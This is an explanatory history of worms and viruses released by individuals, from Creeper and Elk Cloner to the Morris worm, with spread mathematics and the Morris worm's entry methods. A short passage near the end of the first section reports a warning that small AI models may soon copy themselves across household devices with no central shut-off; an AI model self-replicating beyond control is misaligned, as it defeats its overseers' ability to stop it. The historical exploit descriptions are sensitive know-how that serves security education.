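# Self-propagating software released by individuals, from the Morris worm to botnets

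## How worms, viruses and botnets spread, and why one careless author is enough

Self-propagating software copies itself from one computer to the next, so its author doesn't have to break into each machine separately. Programmers have written it since the 1970s, first as an experiment and later as a prank, as vandalism or to make money. In November 1988, the Morris worm reached thousands of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet and disrupted the network for days. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that between 1998 and 2005 individual hackers regularly released programs that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines. Many of these came from lone authors, meaning one to three people with no organisation or state behind them. Worms are hard to control, and much of the damage was accidental.

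### The terms

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to others over a network. A *virus* is code that attaches itself to other programs or disks and spreads when people run or share them, like the one that the student Fred Cohen wrote for a security seminar in November 1983. The press called the 1988 program now known as the Morris worm a virus, but Spafford (1991) argued in *The Internet Worm Incident* that it was a worm because of the way it spread. It ran on its own and broke into one Unix machine after another. The distinction is a little blurred because many email worms did nothing until the recipient opened an attachment. Halstead and Righetti still count them as worms, since the program then mailed itself onward.

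A worm usually needs a *vulnerability* to get into a machine. This is a flaw in software or its settings that lets an outsider do something the owner did not allow. In 1988, for example, a Unix utility that answered queries about users read incoming text without checking that it fitted into the memory set aside for it. An *exploit* is code that uses a vulnerability. The Morris worm sent that utility a text that was too long, which spilled into neighbouring memory and changed what the utility did next. A *patch* is a software update that removes a vulnerability, such as the corrected programs that a group at Berkeley posted the day after the worm was released.

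The *payload* is whatever the program does on an infected machine apart from spreading. The payload of ILOVEYOU, an email worm released in 2000, corrupted documents. Some worms had no payload but still did harm because the traffic from their copying clogged networks. A *botnet* is a set of infected computers that someone controls remotely, often through a central command server. The people behind the Storm Worm of 2007 built one and used it to flood anti-spam websites with traffic.

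### How an outbreak grows

Epidemiologists had the mathematics ready long before anyone needed it for computers. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, applied it to Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. Let N be the number of vulnerable machines, I the number infected so far, and K the number of new infections that each infected machine causes per hour at the start, when nearly every target is still free. Then

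dI/dt = K I (1 − I/N)

The left side is the number of new infections per hour. On the right, I machines would each infect K others per hour if every hit landed on a fresh target. But a share I/N of the hits lands on machines that already carry the worm, and only the remaining share, 1 − I/N, adds anything. If the outbreak starts from a single machine, the solution is

I(t) = N / (1 + (N − 1) e^(−Kt))

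Take N = 100,000 and K = 1 per hour. The numbers then run as follows.

| Hours after release | Machines infected |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 55 |
| 6 | 400 |
| 8 | 2,900 |
| 10 | 18,000 |
| 12 | 62,000 |
| 14 | 92,000 |
| 16 | 99,000 |

Half the machines carry the worm after ln(N − 1)/K hours, or about 11.5. The infected share grows from 1% to 99% in 2 ln(99)/K hours, or about 9.2. An author who released this worm at ten in the evening and checked at five in the morning would find about 1,000 infected machines, roughly 1% of the total. By two in the afternoon, nearly all the machines would be infected.

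While most targets are still uninfected, the number of infected machines has a doubling time of ln(2)/K, about 42 minutes here, whether ten machines are infected or a thousand. The start looks slow only because doubling a few machines adds few infections. The rate peaks at 25,000 new infections an hour, when half the targets are infected. After that, the worm increasingly hits machines it has already infected, and the curve flattens because targets run out, even if nobody has done anything to stop it.

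Early luck can considerably change how fast a worm spreads. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated a worm like Code Red a hundred times. After four hours it had infected 55% of the vulnerable machines on average, but 80% at the 95th percentile, because a few lucky infections in the first minutes are multiplied by every later doubling.

The equation assumes that N is fixed, that every machine can reach every other equally easily, and that an infected machine stays infected. These assumptions fit the viruses of the floppy-disk era badly. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), a statistical study of incidents in a large population of PCs, found that only a small fraction of known viruses had ever turned up in a real incident, partly because users removed many of them faster than they spread, which kept them below the epidemic threshold. Those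 that did spread grew more slowly than exponentially, which the study attributed to people swapping software mostly within small circles. Network worms escape both limits. As Moore and colleagues observe, a worm that needs no human help can spread many orders of magnitude faster than a virus, while people clean up after it at about the same speed as before.

### What a defender can change

N and K are the two quantities a defender can change. For a worm that tries internet addresses at random, K depends on N. The older, still common numbering system has 2^32 addresses (about 4.3 billion), so a machine that sends r probes per hour finds K = r × N / 2^32 vulnerable targets per hour. In the example, where K = 1, each infected machine tries about 43,000 addresses an hour, or 12 a second, to find one victim.

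Patching therefore both slows a worm and reduces the number of machines it can infect. If administrators had patched half of the 100,000 machines before the release, N would be 50,000 and K would be 0.5. The worm would need almost 22 hours instead of 11.5 to reach half of the remaining machines, and the 50,000 patched ones would be immune. Staniford and colleagues estimated K at about 1.8 per hour for Code Red's first outbreak and about 0.7 for its return thirteen days later. This drop fits with owners having fixed somewhat more than half of the servers in between.

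Patching mainly protects machines whose owners install the patch before an outbreak starts. Most of the machines vulnerable to Code Red took sixteen days to get the patch, and thousands still lacked it after six weeks. That is too slow to stop an outbreak that is over in sixteen hours.

Filtering and slowing traffic lower K directly and can start later. If every computer limited how fast it could contact new addresses, and K fell to a tenth of its value, the halfway point in the example would move from 11.5 hours to nearly five days. That would leave much more time to write and install patches. But the growth would still be exponential, and if nobody installed patches in that time, the worm would still reach every vulnerable computer.

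Blocking the worm outright is better if it happens quickly and nearly everywhere. Moore and colleagues tested this on a simulated Code Red with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten probes per second, generously assuming that every uninfected machine would apply the block. Blocking the addresses of infected machines held the outbreak below 1% only if each new address went out within 20 minutes. Blocking any traffic that contained the worm's recognisable code gave defenders two hours, since one sample was enough to stop all copies. Against a worm ten times as fast, defenders had to react within 3 minutes when blocking addresses, or 18 minutes when blocking content, to hold the outbreak to even 10%. When only the hundred best-connected internet providers filtered traffic, covering about 99% of the paths between machines, the faster worm still reached 18% of its targets, however quickly the providers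 reacted.

The author has even less power over the outcome than the defenders, and the equation has no term for the author. Each copy spreads without further instructions, so deleting the original lowers I by one. A recall would need a kill switch, a condition in the code that makes it stop spreading, and the author would have to include it before the release, before knowing that anything had gone wrong. Even a kill switch can fail. Code Red was programmed to stop at midnight UTC on 19 July 2001, but machines with wrong clocks kept spreading it, and it spread again when its code allowed it to restart on 1 August.

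The remaining option is to publish a cure and hope that people get it. In 1988, instructions for stopping the worm went out by mailing list and network news, but Spafford notes that they travelled slowly because many sites had disconnected to keep the worm out. Sending a second worm through the same hole to remove the first is also unreliable, because the first can close the hole after it enters. Botnets are a partial exception because their controllers can send new orders, but only to machines that can still reach the source of those orders.

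### The chance of at least one release

With recall so unlikely, a great deal depends on whether anyone releases the program in the first place. Suppose that n people are able to, and that each does so with probability p over some period, say a year. The chance that a given person refrains is 1 − p, the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of at least one release is

1 − (1 − p)^n

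With a million people and p of one in a million, the chance of at least one release in a year is 63%. A million is a plausible value for n. The small survey behind Halstead and Righetti's study put the number of hobbyist hackers at roughly that, though how many of them would want to release a worm is a separate and more disputed estimate. Over ten such years a release is practically certain, even though on average only one person in a million releases a worm each year.

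People are not all equally careful, and allowing for this makes the argument stronger. If p falls a thousandfold, to one in a billion, for 999,000 of the million people, but is one in a thousand for the other 1,000, the chance of a release is still 63%, and nearly all of it comes from the 1,000. Making the typical person even more careful would change almost nothing, because the outcome depends on the least careful people who are able to act.

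The same formula applies outside computing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses it for any situation in which each of several people can take a step that affects everyone. The people all mean well and differ only in how they judge the step. If the step is harmful and each person has a 16% chance of thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of four people takes it is about 50%. The most optimistic estimate in the group decides the outcome, even though the average estimate is usually much closer to the truth. One of the paper's historical examples also involves something that copies itself. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England, reportedly remarking that "a few rabbits could do little harm". Many others could have imported rabbits but had not.

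The calculation makes two assumptions. One is that people decide independently of one another. In practice, a famous outbreak may inspire imitators, and a prison sentence may deter a whole generation at once. If p were zero in nine years out of ten and ten in a million in the tenth, its average would be unchanged, but the chance of a release in a given year would drop from 63% to 10%, and the releases would come in clusters.

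People's decisions also stop being independent if they reason about one another. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that sensible people would not act on their own impression alone. Someone who cares only about the result should notice that their choice matters only when everybody else has held back, and that so many people holding back is evidence against the idea. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point, and calculate that the threshold for acting should rise steeply even between two people and four. This is a good answer for a committee of scientists but a weak one for worms, because some worm authors were showing off or trying to do damage, and a careless author has, more or less by definition, not thought the matter through.

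The calculation also assumes that all million people are equally able to write a working worm. If only 10,000 of them could, the chance of a release in a year would fall from 63% to about 1%. For most of this history, the skill required has kept n small. Published code, or a tool that does the hard part, can therefore raise the risk from about 1% to 63% without making anyone less careful.

People now raise this precedent for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. They do so because agents could give far more people the necessary skill, and because the least careful user may decide how freely an agent acts. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic warned that small models may be only "months away" from being able to copy themselves across household devices, with "no centralized point to shut off", CBS News reported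 in *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* (2026).

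## Experiments and pranks before the internet worm, 1971 to 1987

Most people who wrote the earliest self-copying programs meant no harm. Some were engineers demonstrating an idea, one was a schoolboy teasing his friends, and one was a student sending Christmas greetings. The effect of their programs on other people's machines depended much more on who ran those machines than on what the programmers intended.

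### Creeper and Reaper

In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), wrote Creeper for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. He was working on software that would let a program move between computers, for example from a busy east coast machine to one on the west coast, where it was still early morning. Creeper showed that this could work. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how Creeper began printing a file, stopped, found another computer with the same operating system (TENEX), moved there with its files and carried on.

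Thomas's version of Creeper only moved between machines, but Ray Tomlinson, better known for inventing email, wrote a version that sometimes also copied itself, which made it a worm. In OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*, he recalled imagining a program that would find more data elsewhere and send a copy of itself to analyse it. Each copy would end when its work was done. But a bug might make copies revisit the same data and multiply forever, so Tomlinson also wrote Reaper, which searched the network for copies of Creeper and shut them down. Reaper had to detect when it had finished, which was easy with only about 28 TENEX machines to check, provided the network stayed connected.

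Tomlinson said that Creeper, which many accounts call the first computer virus, caused no problems and that BBN ran it only a few times, mostly on its own machines. He wrote Reaper "purely to get the satisfaction of having done it". Creeper could enter only computers whose operators had agreed to install the software that received it, so there was little risk in trying out a self-copying program there.

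### The worms at Xerox PARC

John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, which had over 100 Alto computers on a local network. Many stood idle at night, and Shoch and Hupp wanted to run programs across them as if they were one large computer. They called these programs worms after the unstoppable "tapeworm" in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*.

A worm consisted of *segments*, each a copy running on a different machine. In the simplest design, every segment carried the number of machines the worm should occupy. If the worm was too small, a segment queried machines in order of network address to find an idle one. Idle Altos ran a memory test that replied that they were free. The segment then sent the Alto a request to restart over the network and load a copy of the worm. Such a request could not restart a busy Alto, and Shoch and Hupp left out any code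 for using local disks so that the worm could not damage a colleague's files.

To keep the number of segments steady, each segment regularly reported to all the others. A worm with n segments needed n(n − 1) messages per round, or 6 for three segments and 9,900 for a hundred. The method worked well for many of the worms, which had only three or four segments, enough to survive the loss of one machine. When a segment went silent, the others removed it from their lists and assigned one machine to find a replacement. Growth was supposed to stop at the chosen size, whereas Code Red's growth was limited mainly by the supply of vulnerable servers.

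One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running as a test. By morning, dozens of machines had crashed. If someone restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm took over the machine and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected but did not establish that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines and could no longer start properly. The worm was designed to keep a fixed number of segments running, so each time a segment failed to start, it tried another machine, and the crashes spread through the building.

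Some of the Altos were behind locked doors, and nobody could tell which ones still carried a working segment. Shoch and Hupp had worried beforehand that something like this might happen and had built in an emergency stop. They used a separate program to send a special packet across the network that ordered every worm to halt, and all of them did. People then had to restart 100 dead machines by hand. The packet would not have stopped a running copy if the corruption had damaged the code that handled it.

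Worms could also outgrow their limit without any corruption. If a worm had two segments at opposite ends of a cable and someone unplugged the device joining the cable's two halves, each segment would lose contact with the other and start a replacement on another machine. Once the halves were reconnected, the worm would occupy four machines instead of two. Shoch and Hupp responded by making segments exchange more information and shut down if they repeatedly had trouble receiving reports. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could shrink or stop any worm that grew too large. After this the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

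### Elk Cloner and the floppy disk

Rich Skrenta, a fifteen-year-old near Pittsburgh, liked to alter the disks he swapped with friends so that taunting messages appeared on their screens. Many friends stopped accepting his disks. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The father of the virus* (2007), Skrenta spent a winter break working out how to get the messages onto disks automatically, and in early 1982 he began circulating the result, Elk Cloner, at school and at a local computer club.

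Starting an Apple II computer from an infected floppy disk loaded the virus into memory. If the user then inserted another disk and listed its files or loaded a program, the virus checked that disk for its own mark and copied itself there if it found none. It also counted how often each disk had started a computer. On the fiftieth start, pressing the reset keys displayed a poem that included the words "It will get on all your disks; it will infiltrate your chips."

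*The Program with a Personality* (2020), a technical analysis of Elk Cloner, lists 14 effects. On the fifteenth start, the text appeared in inverted colours, and on the fortieth, pressing the reset keys froze the machine. From the seventy-fifth, the computer restarted four times in a row. Most of these effects looked like temporary hardware faults, and another restart cleared them. Few people would have suspected a virus anyway. When Skrenta's maths teacher found Elk Cloner on a disk, he accused Skrenta of breaking into his office.

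Skrenta was curious how far his program would spread, so he gave each batch of disks a new serial number. If he came across an infected disk, he could tell which batch it came from. He had no way to recall the copies, and he kept hearing of victims for years, including a sailor during the first Gulf War, almost a decade later.

Still, Elk Cloner probably spread slowly. *The Program with a Personality* reports a search of 9,368 old Apple II disk images that found no copies of the virus, although 2,422 of the images could have carried it. This is weak evidence about 1982, because the images are whatever people happened to preserve and upload decades later. But it fits the way the virus worked. Somebody had to carry an infected disk to another computer, start the machine from it and then use a clean disk without restarting, so people who restarted with every new disk never passed it on.

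The Philadelphia Inquirer also describes Brain, a 1986 virus for Microsoft's operating system. Two brothers in Pakistan wrote it, purportedly to punish software pirates, and it displayed the phone number of their computer shop. *A History Of Computer Viruses* (Highland, 1997) records that it had reached the University of Delaware by October 1987.

### Cohen's experiments and his proof

A virus could spread much faster on a computer that many people shared. Fred Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, measured how much faster in November 1983. A virus can spread this way without a vulnerability in the software. A program on a shared Unix machine normally runs with the rights of whoever starts it, so an infected program can change any other program that person is allowed to change. When another user runs one of those programs, the virus can infect whatever programs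 that user is allowed to change, and once an administrator runs one, the virus has access to everything.

Cohen wrote the virus in eight hours, put it into a new program that drew diagrams of how files were organised, and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. He had the administrators' consent, controlled each infection by hand, did no damage and cleaned up afterwards. *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) reports that all five attacks gained full access in under an hour. The average time was under 30 minutes, and the shortest was under five. Even users who knew about the test infected their own files. Cohen had expected the attacks to succeed, but their speed surprised him.

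In August 1984 he monitored two systems to see how their users shared programs. Administrators tended to try new programs as soon as someone announced them. On the larger system, he estimated that a virus starting from an ordinary user would spread to 24 others on average, in about ten hours. From one of the five system accounts, it would spread to 160 in about a minute. Most of the spread depended on a few well-connected accounts, so protecting those could slow a virus a great deal.

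The administrators of the first system reacted by banning further security experiments, including some that might have improved its defences. In July 1984, however, Cohen got two weeks on a Univac computer with a stricter, military-style design, meant to stop secrets leaking from higher security levels to lower ones. His virus spread from a lower level to a higher one, which the rules permitted. He needed only 26 hours of computer time, although he had never used that type of machine.

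Cohen thought the bans were a mistake because they only stop people who would have behaved well anyway. This is a good point, and similar to the earlier argument about the least careful person. But the administrators also had reason to worry, since a test by careful engineers at Xerox had crashed 100 machines.

If bans can't stop everyone, one might hope for a program that recognises every virus before it runs. In Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, he proved that no such program can exist. The argument is short:

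1. Suppose that somebody has written a detector, D, that can examine any program and always gives the right answer to the question of whether it is a virus, meaning that it infects other programs.
2. Write a new program, C, that runs D on C itself and then does the opposite of what D predicts.
3. If D's answer is "virus", C infects nothing. Then C is not a virus, and D is wrong.
4. If D's answer is "not a virus", C infects another program. Then C is a virus, and D is wrong again.
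5. D is wrong about C in both cases, so a detector that is always right is impossible.

The proof rules out a perfect detector but still allows useful ones. D might be wrong about C but right about every virus that anyone has released. A detector can also catch more viruses if its users accept some false alarms. Cohen notes that any particular virus can be detected, for instance by a distinctive first line, but that its author can then change that line. In *Does Your Computer Have a Virus?*, published in the Los Angeles Times in January 1988, he said, "There are only imperfect defenses that work in lots and lots of ..."

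### The Christmas Tree program

In December 1987 a student at the university in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, West Germany, wrote a self-propagating program that drew a Christmas tree on the screen, and IBM had to deal with it. Virus Bulletin (1990) reports that the student said he had only wanted to send greetings to friends within the university.

The program arrived as a file in the mailboxes of IBM mainframe users. Anyone who opened it saw program code, with a note saying that reading the code was "no fun at all" and that they should just type "christmas" (Ducklin, 2022, *The CHRISTMA EXEC network worm*). Doing so displayed the tree and a greeting. Meanwhile, the program read the user's address book and a record of past contacts, and sent a copy of itself to everyone listed in them. Email worms used the same method from 1999 onwards.

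The student's explanation may well be true, since the program had no destructive payload and deleted its own file after running. But it sent itself to every contact of every person who ran it, including those outside Clausthal. Suppose each user had 50 contacts and one recipient in ten ran the program by typing "christmas". Each run would then lead to five more, and in the fourth round 625 people would send about 31,000 copies. For the chain to die out, fewer than one recipient in 50 would have to run the program. A trial among a few friends who mostly wrote to one another would have shown little of this growth, because the copies would have gone back to the same people.

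The first known infection was at Clausthal on 9 December. From there the program spread through the European academic network EARN to BITNET, a network of American universities, and on to VNET, IBM's internal network. IBM's spokeswoman dated the trouble there to 11 December, as does a news item of 12 December reproduced in CompuServe Magazine's *Virus History Timeline* (1990). Virus Bulletin therefore can't be right in dating the program's arrival at IBM to 15 December and the standstill to the 17th.

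Accounts differ about how bad it was. IBM's spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that extra traffic had slowed the mail and called it "an inconvenience, really". The news item in CompuServe Magazine describes computers jammed for up to 90 minutes at plants across the United States. Several employees who could not stop the message from unfolding switched off their machines and lost unsaved work. According to Time, the mail system eventually crashed, and a warning over the loudspeakers came too late to prevent it. IBM had an obvious reason to play the incident down, but in *Merry christma*, its own researchers Capek, Chess and colleagues (2003) call the program's effect inside the company surprising.

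IBM nevertheless trapped the file and stopped it from spreading on the same day. It temporarily turned off some links, told employees to delete the file if they received it, and wrote a program to remove the remaining copies. It could act quickly because it ran the network and employed the people on it. Xerox had the same advantage when it halted its worms with a single packet. Nobody had that kind of control over the disks that Skrenta's schoolmates took home, or over all the universities on EARN and BITNET, which ran their own computers. The internet of 1988 was also made up of separately run sites, and when the Morris worm appeared eleven months later, each site had to remove it itself.

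## The Morris worm of 1988

The internet of 1988 was a research network connecting computers at universities, laboratories, companies and military sites. Spafford writes in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that most of the people who ran these computers were computing professionals. Many of the machines used versions of the Unix operating system from the University of California, Berkeley. Orman (2003) recalls in *The Morris Worm* that most sites had probably had intruders of some kind. Unix users had also heard of viruses, but many dismissed them as a hygiene problem for people who swapped games on floppy disks.

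Robert Tappan Morris, a computer science graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm into this network on the evening of 2 November. At his trial, he did not deny writing and releasing it, but said he had not intended any damage. He was convicted but not sentenced to prison. Fifteen years later he had still not publicly explained why he released the worm.

The code partly supports him. It had no destructive payload, although adding one would have been easy. But it was designed to avoid detection, it had no kill switch, and starting it took a complicated command that nobody would type by accident. Orman infers that Morris wanted a program that ran everywhere without anyone noticing. This is plausible, since the overload that made the worm famous also exposed it. However, Spafford warned against inferring motives from code, and noted that Cornell's inquiry had found comments in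 Morris's files that hinted at something more sinister.

### The ways in

The Morris worm mostly looked for its next targets in files on the infected machine that listed other computers the machine or its users dealt with. Code Red, a later worm, tried internet addresses at random. The Morris worm especially targeted gateways, the machines that connect one network to another. It had four ways of getting into a target.

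One of the programs the worm exploited was sendmail, which handled email on most Berkeley-style Unix machines. Sendmail had a debugging option that let a tester address a message to a command instead of a person, and the receiving machine would run the command. Many manufacturers and administrators left the option on because sendmail was hard to configure. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), who belonged to an MIT group that analyzed the worm, report in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that several people had already complained to Berkeley, but the next version still came with the option switched on.

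The worm also exploited the finger service, which answered queries about users. The service set aside room for 512 characters of incoming text, and the worm sent 536. The extra characters overwrote the record of where the program should continue, so the program ran instructions in the worm's text and gave the worm a command line. This worked only on VAX computers. On Sun workstations, the finger service crashed. Three graduate students at Purdue University later wrote a version for Suns in less than three hours, so it is odd that Morris had not written one.

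The worm also exploited trust between machines. Unix let users list other computers from which they could log in without a password. This trust was often mutual, so the worm looked up which machines its current host trusted and tried to log in to them.

Finally, the worm guessed passwords. Unix stored them in scrambled form, in a file that every user could read. The worm scrambled its guesses in the same way and compared the results, which left no trace in the security logs. It tried a blank password, variations on the user's name, a list of 432 words, and then the machine's spelling dictionary. Some sites reported that this quickly broke over half their passwords. Because people reuse passwords, the worm then tried each password it found on the same person's accounts on other machines.

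After breaking into a computer, the worm installed a 99-line program that fetched the rest of the worm from the machine that had sent it. The worm could run only on the VAX and the Sun 3, the two kinds of computer for which Morris had prepared versions. To avoid attention, it took the name of an ordinary Unix command interpreter and replaced itself with a new process about every three minutes, so that no process ran long enough to stand out.

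In *The Internet Worm Program*, Spafford (1988) was unimpressed by the code and thought its author was inexperienced, rushed or sloppy. He wrote that he could easily think of several dozen people who could have made a more virulent worm with fewer mistakes, but that all of them were too responsible to do it.

### The one-in-seven rule

In the growth equation for Code Red, a hit on a machine that already carries the worm adds nothing. The Morris worm could run many times over on the same machine, and every copy used processor time. Morris therefore needed a way to thin out the copies. Spafford reconstructed it from the decompiled code:

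1. With a chance of one in seven, a new copy skipped the check for other copies. It also ignored all later checks, so it never had to quit.
2. Otherwise, it tried to contact another copy on the same machine. If none answered, it stayed and listened for later arrivals.
3. If one did answer, the two exchanged random numbers. If the sum was even, the new copy had to quit, and if it was odd, the old one did.
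4. The loser did not quit at once. It first tried the obvious passwords on every account, and then about ten words from its list, and it went on attacking other machines in the meantime.
5. If anything went wrong during the check, the copy stayed for good, as if it had skipped the check.

Spafford thought the exception in step 1 was probably there to defeat a decoy. Without it, an administrator could have run a harmless program that responded like a worm and made every new copy quit. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, which draws on court documents, confirms that Morris worried about this. But it describes the rule differently, saying that the worm checked whether a machine already had a copy and duplicated itself at every seventh "yes". Spafford's version is more reliable because it comes from the code. In both versions, about one arrival in seven leaves a lasting extra copy, but in Spafford's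 the other six also use processor time before a copy quits.

A one-in-seven rate is high enough for copies to multiply quickly. If each copy reaches an already infected machine seven times an hour, one of those visits leaves a lasting extra copy, and the load doubles every hour. A machine that starts with one copy has 64 after six hours and 128 after seven, even if the worm infects no new machines.

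With one in 70 instead, the number of copies would have grown by 10% an hour and taken about 44 hours to reach 64, by which time Berkeley had published its patches. But decoys would also have been much more effective. At seven visits an hour, a decoy would have kept the worm out for about ten hours on average, compared with about one hour under Morris's rule.

The real numbers were at least as bad as those in the example. A machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged over 225 infection attempts through the finger service in seven and a half hours, or over 30 an hour, all from Cornell. A gateway at the University of Utah normally had fewer than ten processes waiting to run, but it had 100 within about an hour of infection.

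The errors in step 5 made the overload worse. Eichin and Rochlis point out that when several copies arrived on a clean machine within a few seconds, they all looked for an existing copy, found none and tried to become the listener. One succeeded and the rest became permanent. On a slow machine, the exchange of numbers could also time out, with the same result. Extra copies slowed the machine, and the slower it got, the more copies became permanent. Spafford thought the one-in-seven exception was probably the main cause of the overload, while Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on these timing errors. Nobody measured how much each contributed.

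Spafford concluded that Morris had not understood how the worm would spread or how much load it would create. He thought indifference was less likely, because someone who didn't care would probably not have made the worm check for existing copies of itself. The engineers at Xerox had made a similar mistake, but unlike Morris, they had an emergency stop.

### From release to cure

The times below are in US Eastern Standard Time and come from Spafford's chronology, except for the first, which is from Eichin and Rochlis. Some are approximate because computers crashed or had wrong clocks.

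| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| **2 November**, 17:01 | The worm starts on a machine at Cornell, either as a last test or as the release |
| 18:00 | It reaches a public machine at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory |
| 18:30 | A machine in Pittsburgh infects one at the RAND Corporation |
| 21:00 | Stanford discovers the worm |
| 22:04 | It enters Berkeley, where two programmers soon notice the unusual load |
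| 23:40 | Berkeley identifies two of the ways in, including sendmail |
| **3 November**, 00:21 | The worm infects Princeton's main computer, which crashes under the load |
| 02:38 | A message from Berkeley tells a mailing list, "We are under attack" |
| 03:34 | An anonymous warning goes out with three steps for stopping the worm |
| 05:54 | Keith Bostic of Berkeley sends out a patch for sendmail |
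| 08:07 | A colleague of Bostic's works out the finger attack, but his email lies unread for over 12 hours |
| 11:30 | The military cuts the mail links between its own network, Milnet, and the Arpanet |
| 14:50 | Purdue finds that machines with the sendmail patch are catching the worm again |
| 18:00 | Purdue also works out the finger attack, but a mail error keeps the explanation from leaving the campus |
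| 19:19 | Bostic sends patches for both programs, which arrive damaged at many sites |
| 21:20 | Purdue confirms a simple trick that blocks infection |
| **4 November**, 05:00 | The MIT group finishes decompiling the worm |
| 09:00 | The Berkeley group finishes too |
| 17:20 | Bostic sends out the final patches |

Patches for both programs were ready about 26 hours after the worm's release, and the final patches after about 48. Most machines were back on the internet by 8 November, but a few copies of the worm were still attacking other machines in early December.

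At first, many people didn't realise they were dealing with a worm. *A Tour of the Worm*, by Donn Seeley of the University of Utah, describes how restarting a computer helped for only a few minutes before mysterious processes overloaded it again. Spafford thought the trouble at Purdue was an old hardware fault and asked for a restart. At MIT's Media Laboratory, a group killed some strange processes, went out for dinner and ice cream, and only afterwards worked out what was happening.

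Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom Morris had phoned, wrote the anonymous warning of 03:34. It advised people to turn off sendmail's debugging option and to shut down or repair the finger service. The warning could have saved a lot of time. As far as Eichin and Rochlis knew, nobody else had discovered the finger attack by then, and Berkeley did not send out a patch for it until almost 16 hours later.

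But within a quarter of an hour the warning got stuck at a relay, a computer that forwarded mail for other sites and was off the network for most of the crisis. Eichin and Rochlis write that the message waited there for 20 hours, but the time stamps they reproduce show almost 47. The warning reached MIT's main campus system at 05:59 on 5 November, more than 12 hours after the final patches.

Many other sites had shut down their mail or left the network. Leaving was sensible for a single site, since it kept the worm out. Turning off only the mail was a mistake, because the worm had other ways in and the site could no longer receive instructions. Either choice also disrupted mail for any sites that relied on that site to relay it. MIT and Berkeley stayed connected throughout, and Eichin and Rochlis think this is why the two could work together so well.

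No organisation was in charge of the response. At Berkeley, the programmers who maintained the university's version of Unix wrote the patches, with help from visitors. Most of the MIT group belonged to a volunteer student computing club. They took the code apart by hand and watched the worm run on a test workstation. They did not completely isolate the workstation, because it relied on services elsewhere on the network, and they saw the worm try to break into a gateway. At Purdue, Spafford started a mailing list that grew to over 300 people. Morris had prepared for decoys but not for the 21:20 trick, which also came from Purdue and involved creating a directory with the name the worm used for its program file.

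The groups had trouble knowing whom to trust. When MIT phoned Berkeley before dawn on 4 November to exchange code, the man who answered suspected that the callers were behind the attack. Eichin and Rochlis also wondered how anyone could be sure a patch sent by email in the middle of the night really came from Bostic. Most of the groups agreed not to publish the decompiled code, because someone could have added a destructive line or two and released it again. Spafford thought withholding it would help only for a while, and by 8 December he knew of at least eleven decompiled versions.

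### How many machines

Most accounts say that the worm infected 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet. The figure comes from an interview on the evening of 3 November, when two MIT officials told a Boston television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000 were infected. Reporters applied the 10% to the whole internet to get 6,000, and many of them soon wrote that the worm had hit "at least" that many.

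Eichin and Rochlis, whose colleagues gave the interview, call the 10% "a pure guess". If the two officials had said 5%, the estimate would have been 3,000. Even an exact count at MIT would have been a poor guide to other sites, because the infection rate depended heavily on which computers a site owned. The worm attacked the University of Pennsylvania 210 times in 12 hours without finding a susceptible machine. At the research institute SRI, between a third and a half of about 120 machines were infected.

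Later estimates are no more certain. Spafford first wrote that the worm had affected less than 5% of machines, which would be under 3,000, and in 2003 he gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000. Orman says at least one in 20, which contradicts Spafford's first figure. She also notes that nobody mapped the spread systematically while the evidence was fresh, so nobody knows which of the worm's methods of entry worked best either. The evidence supports little more than a rough estimate of a few thousand machines.

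### What changed afterwards

On 8 November about 50 people met officials of the National Computer Security Center, a US government body whose chief scientist was Morris's father. They concluded that the worm had been stopped so quickly almost entirely because Unix experts happened to know one another, and they recommended a permanent crisis centre. Nothing came of the recommendation until 29 November, when an intruder used a flaw in a file transfer program to break into a Milnet machine. The military again cut the links to the Arpanet and tried to pass the cut off as a test, which led to two days of rumours.

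After this second scare, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (now the CERT Coordination Center) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT was to be the central point of contact for security emergencies, but only on the Arpanet and Milnet. Other networks were expected to set up their own teams, including BITNET, which the Christmas Tree program had crossed a year earlier. Spafford (1989), in *The Internet Worm*, also noted that CERT was recruiting volunteers from federal agencies and the laboratories they funded, but had apparently made little effort to recruit from industry and universities, where the fix had come from.

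CERT became a trusted source of information about flaws and patches, but Orman points out that it could only document problems and had no power over how companies wrote software. By 2003 its database held at least 200 reports of overflows like the one in the finger service. Orman also doubts that the worm led to firewalls, the filters that now separate most organisations' networks from the internet. Engineers had begun working on them earlier and for other reasons.

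In 1988 Spafford hoped that people would build and run computers more carefully. In 2003 he wrote that they had failed either to learn the lessons or to value them. Overflows accounted for more than a quarter of newly reported flaws, and manufacturers still shipped software with risky options switched on, for much the same reason sendmail's debugging option had been on. Administrators often learned of new problems from mailing lists or newspapers, as they had in 1988. CERT's announcements came weeks or months later, if at all.

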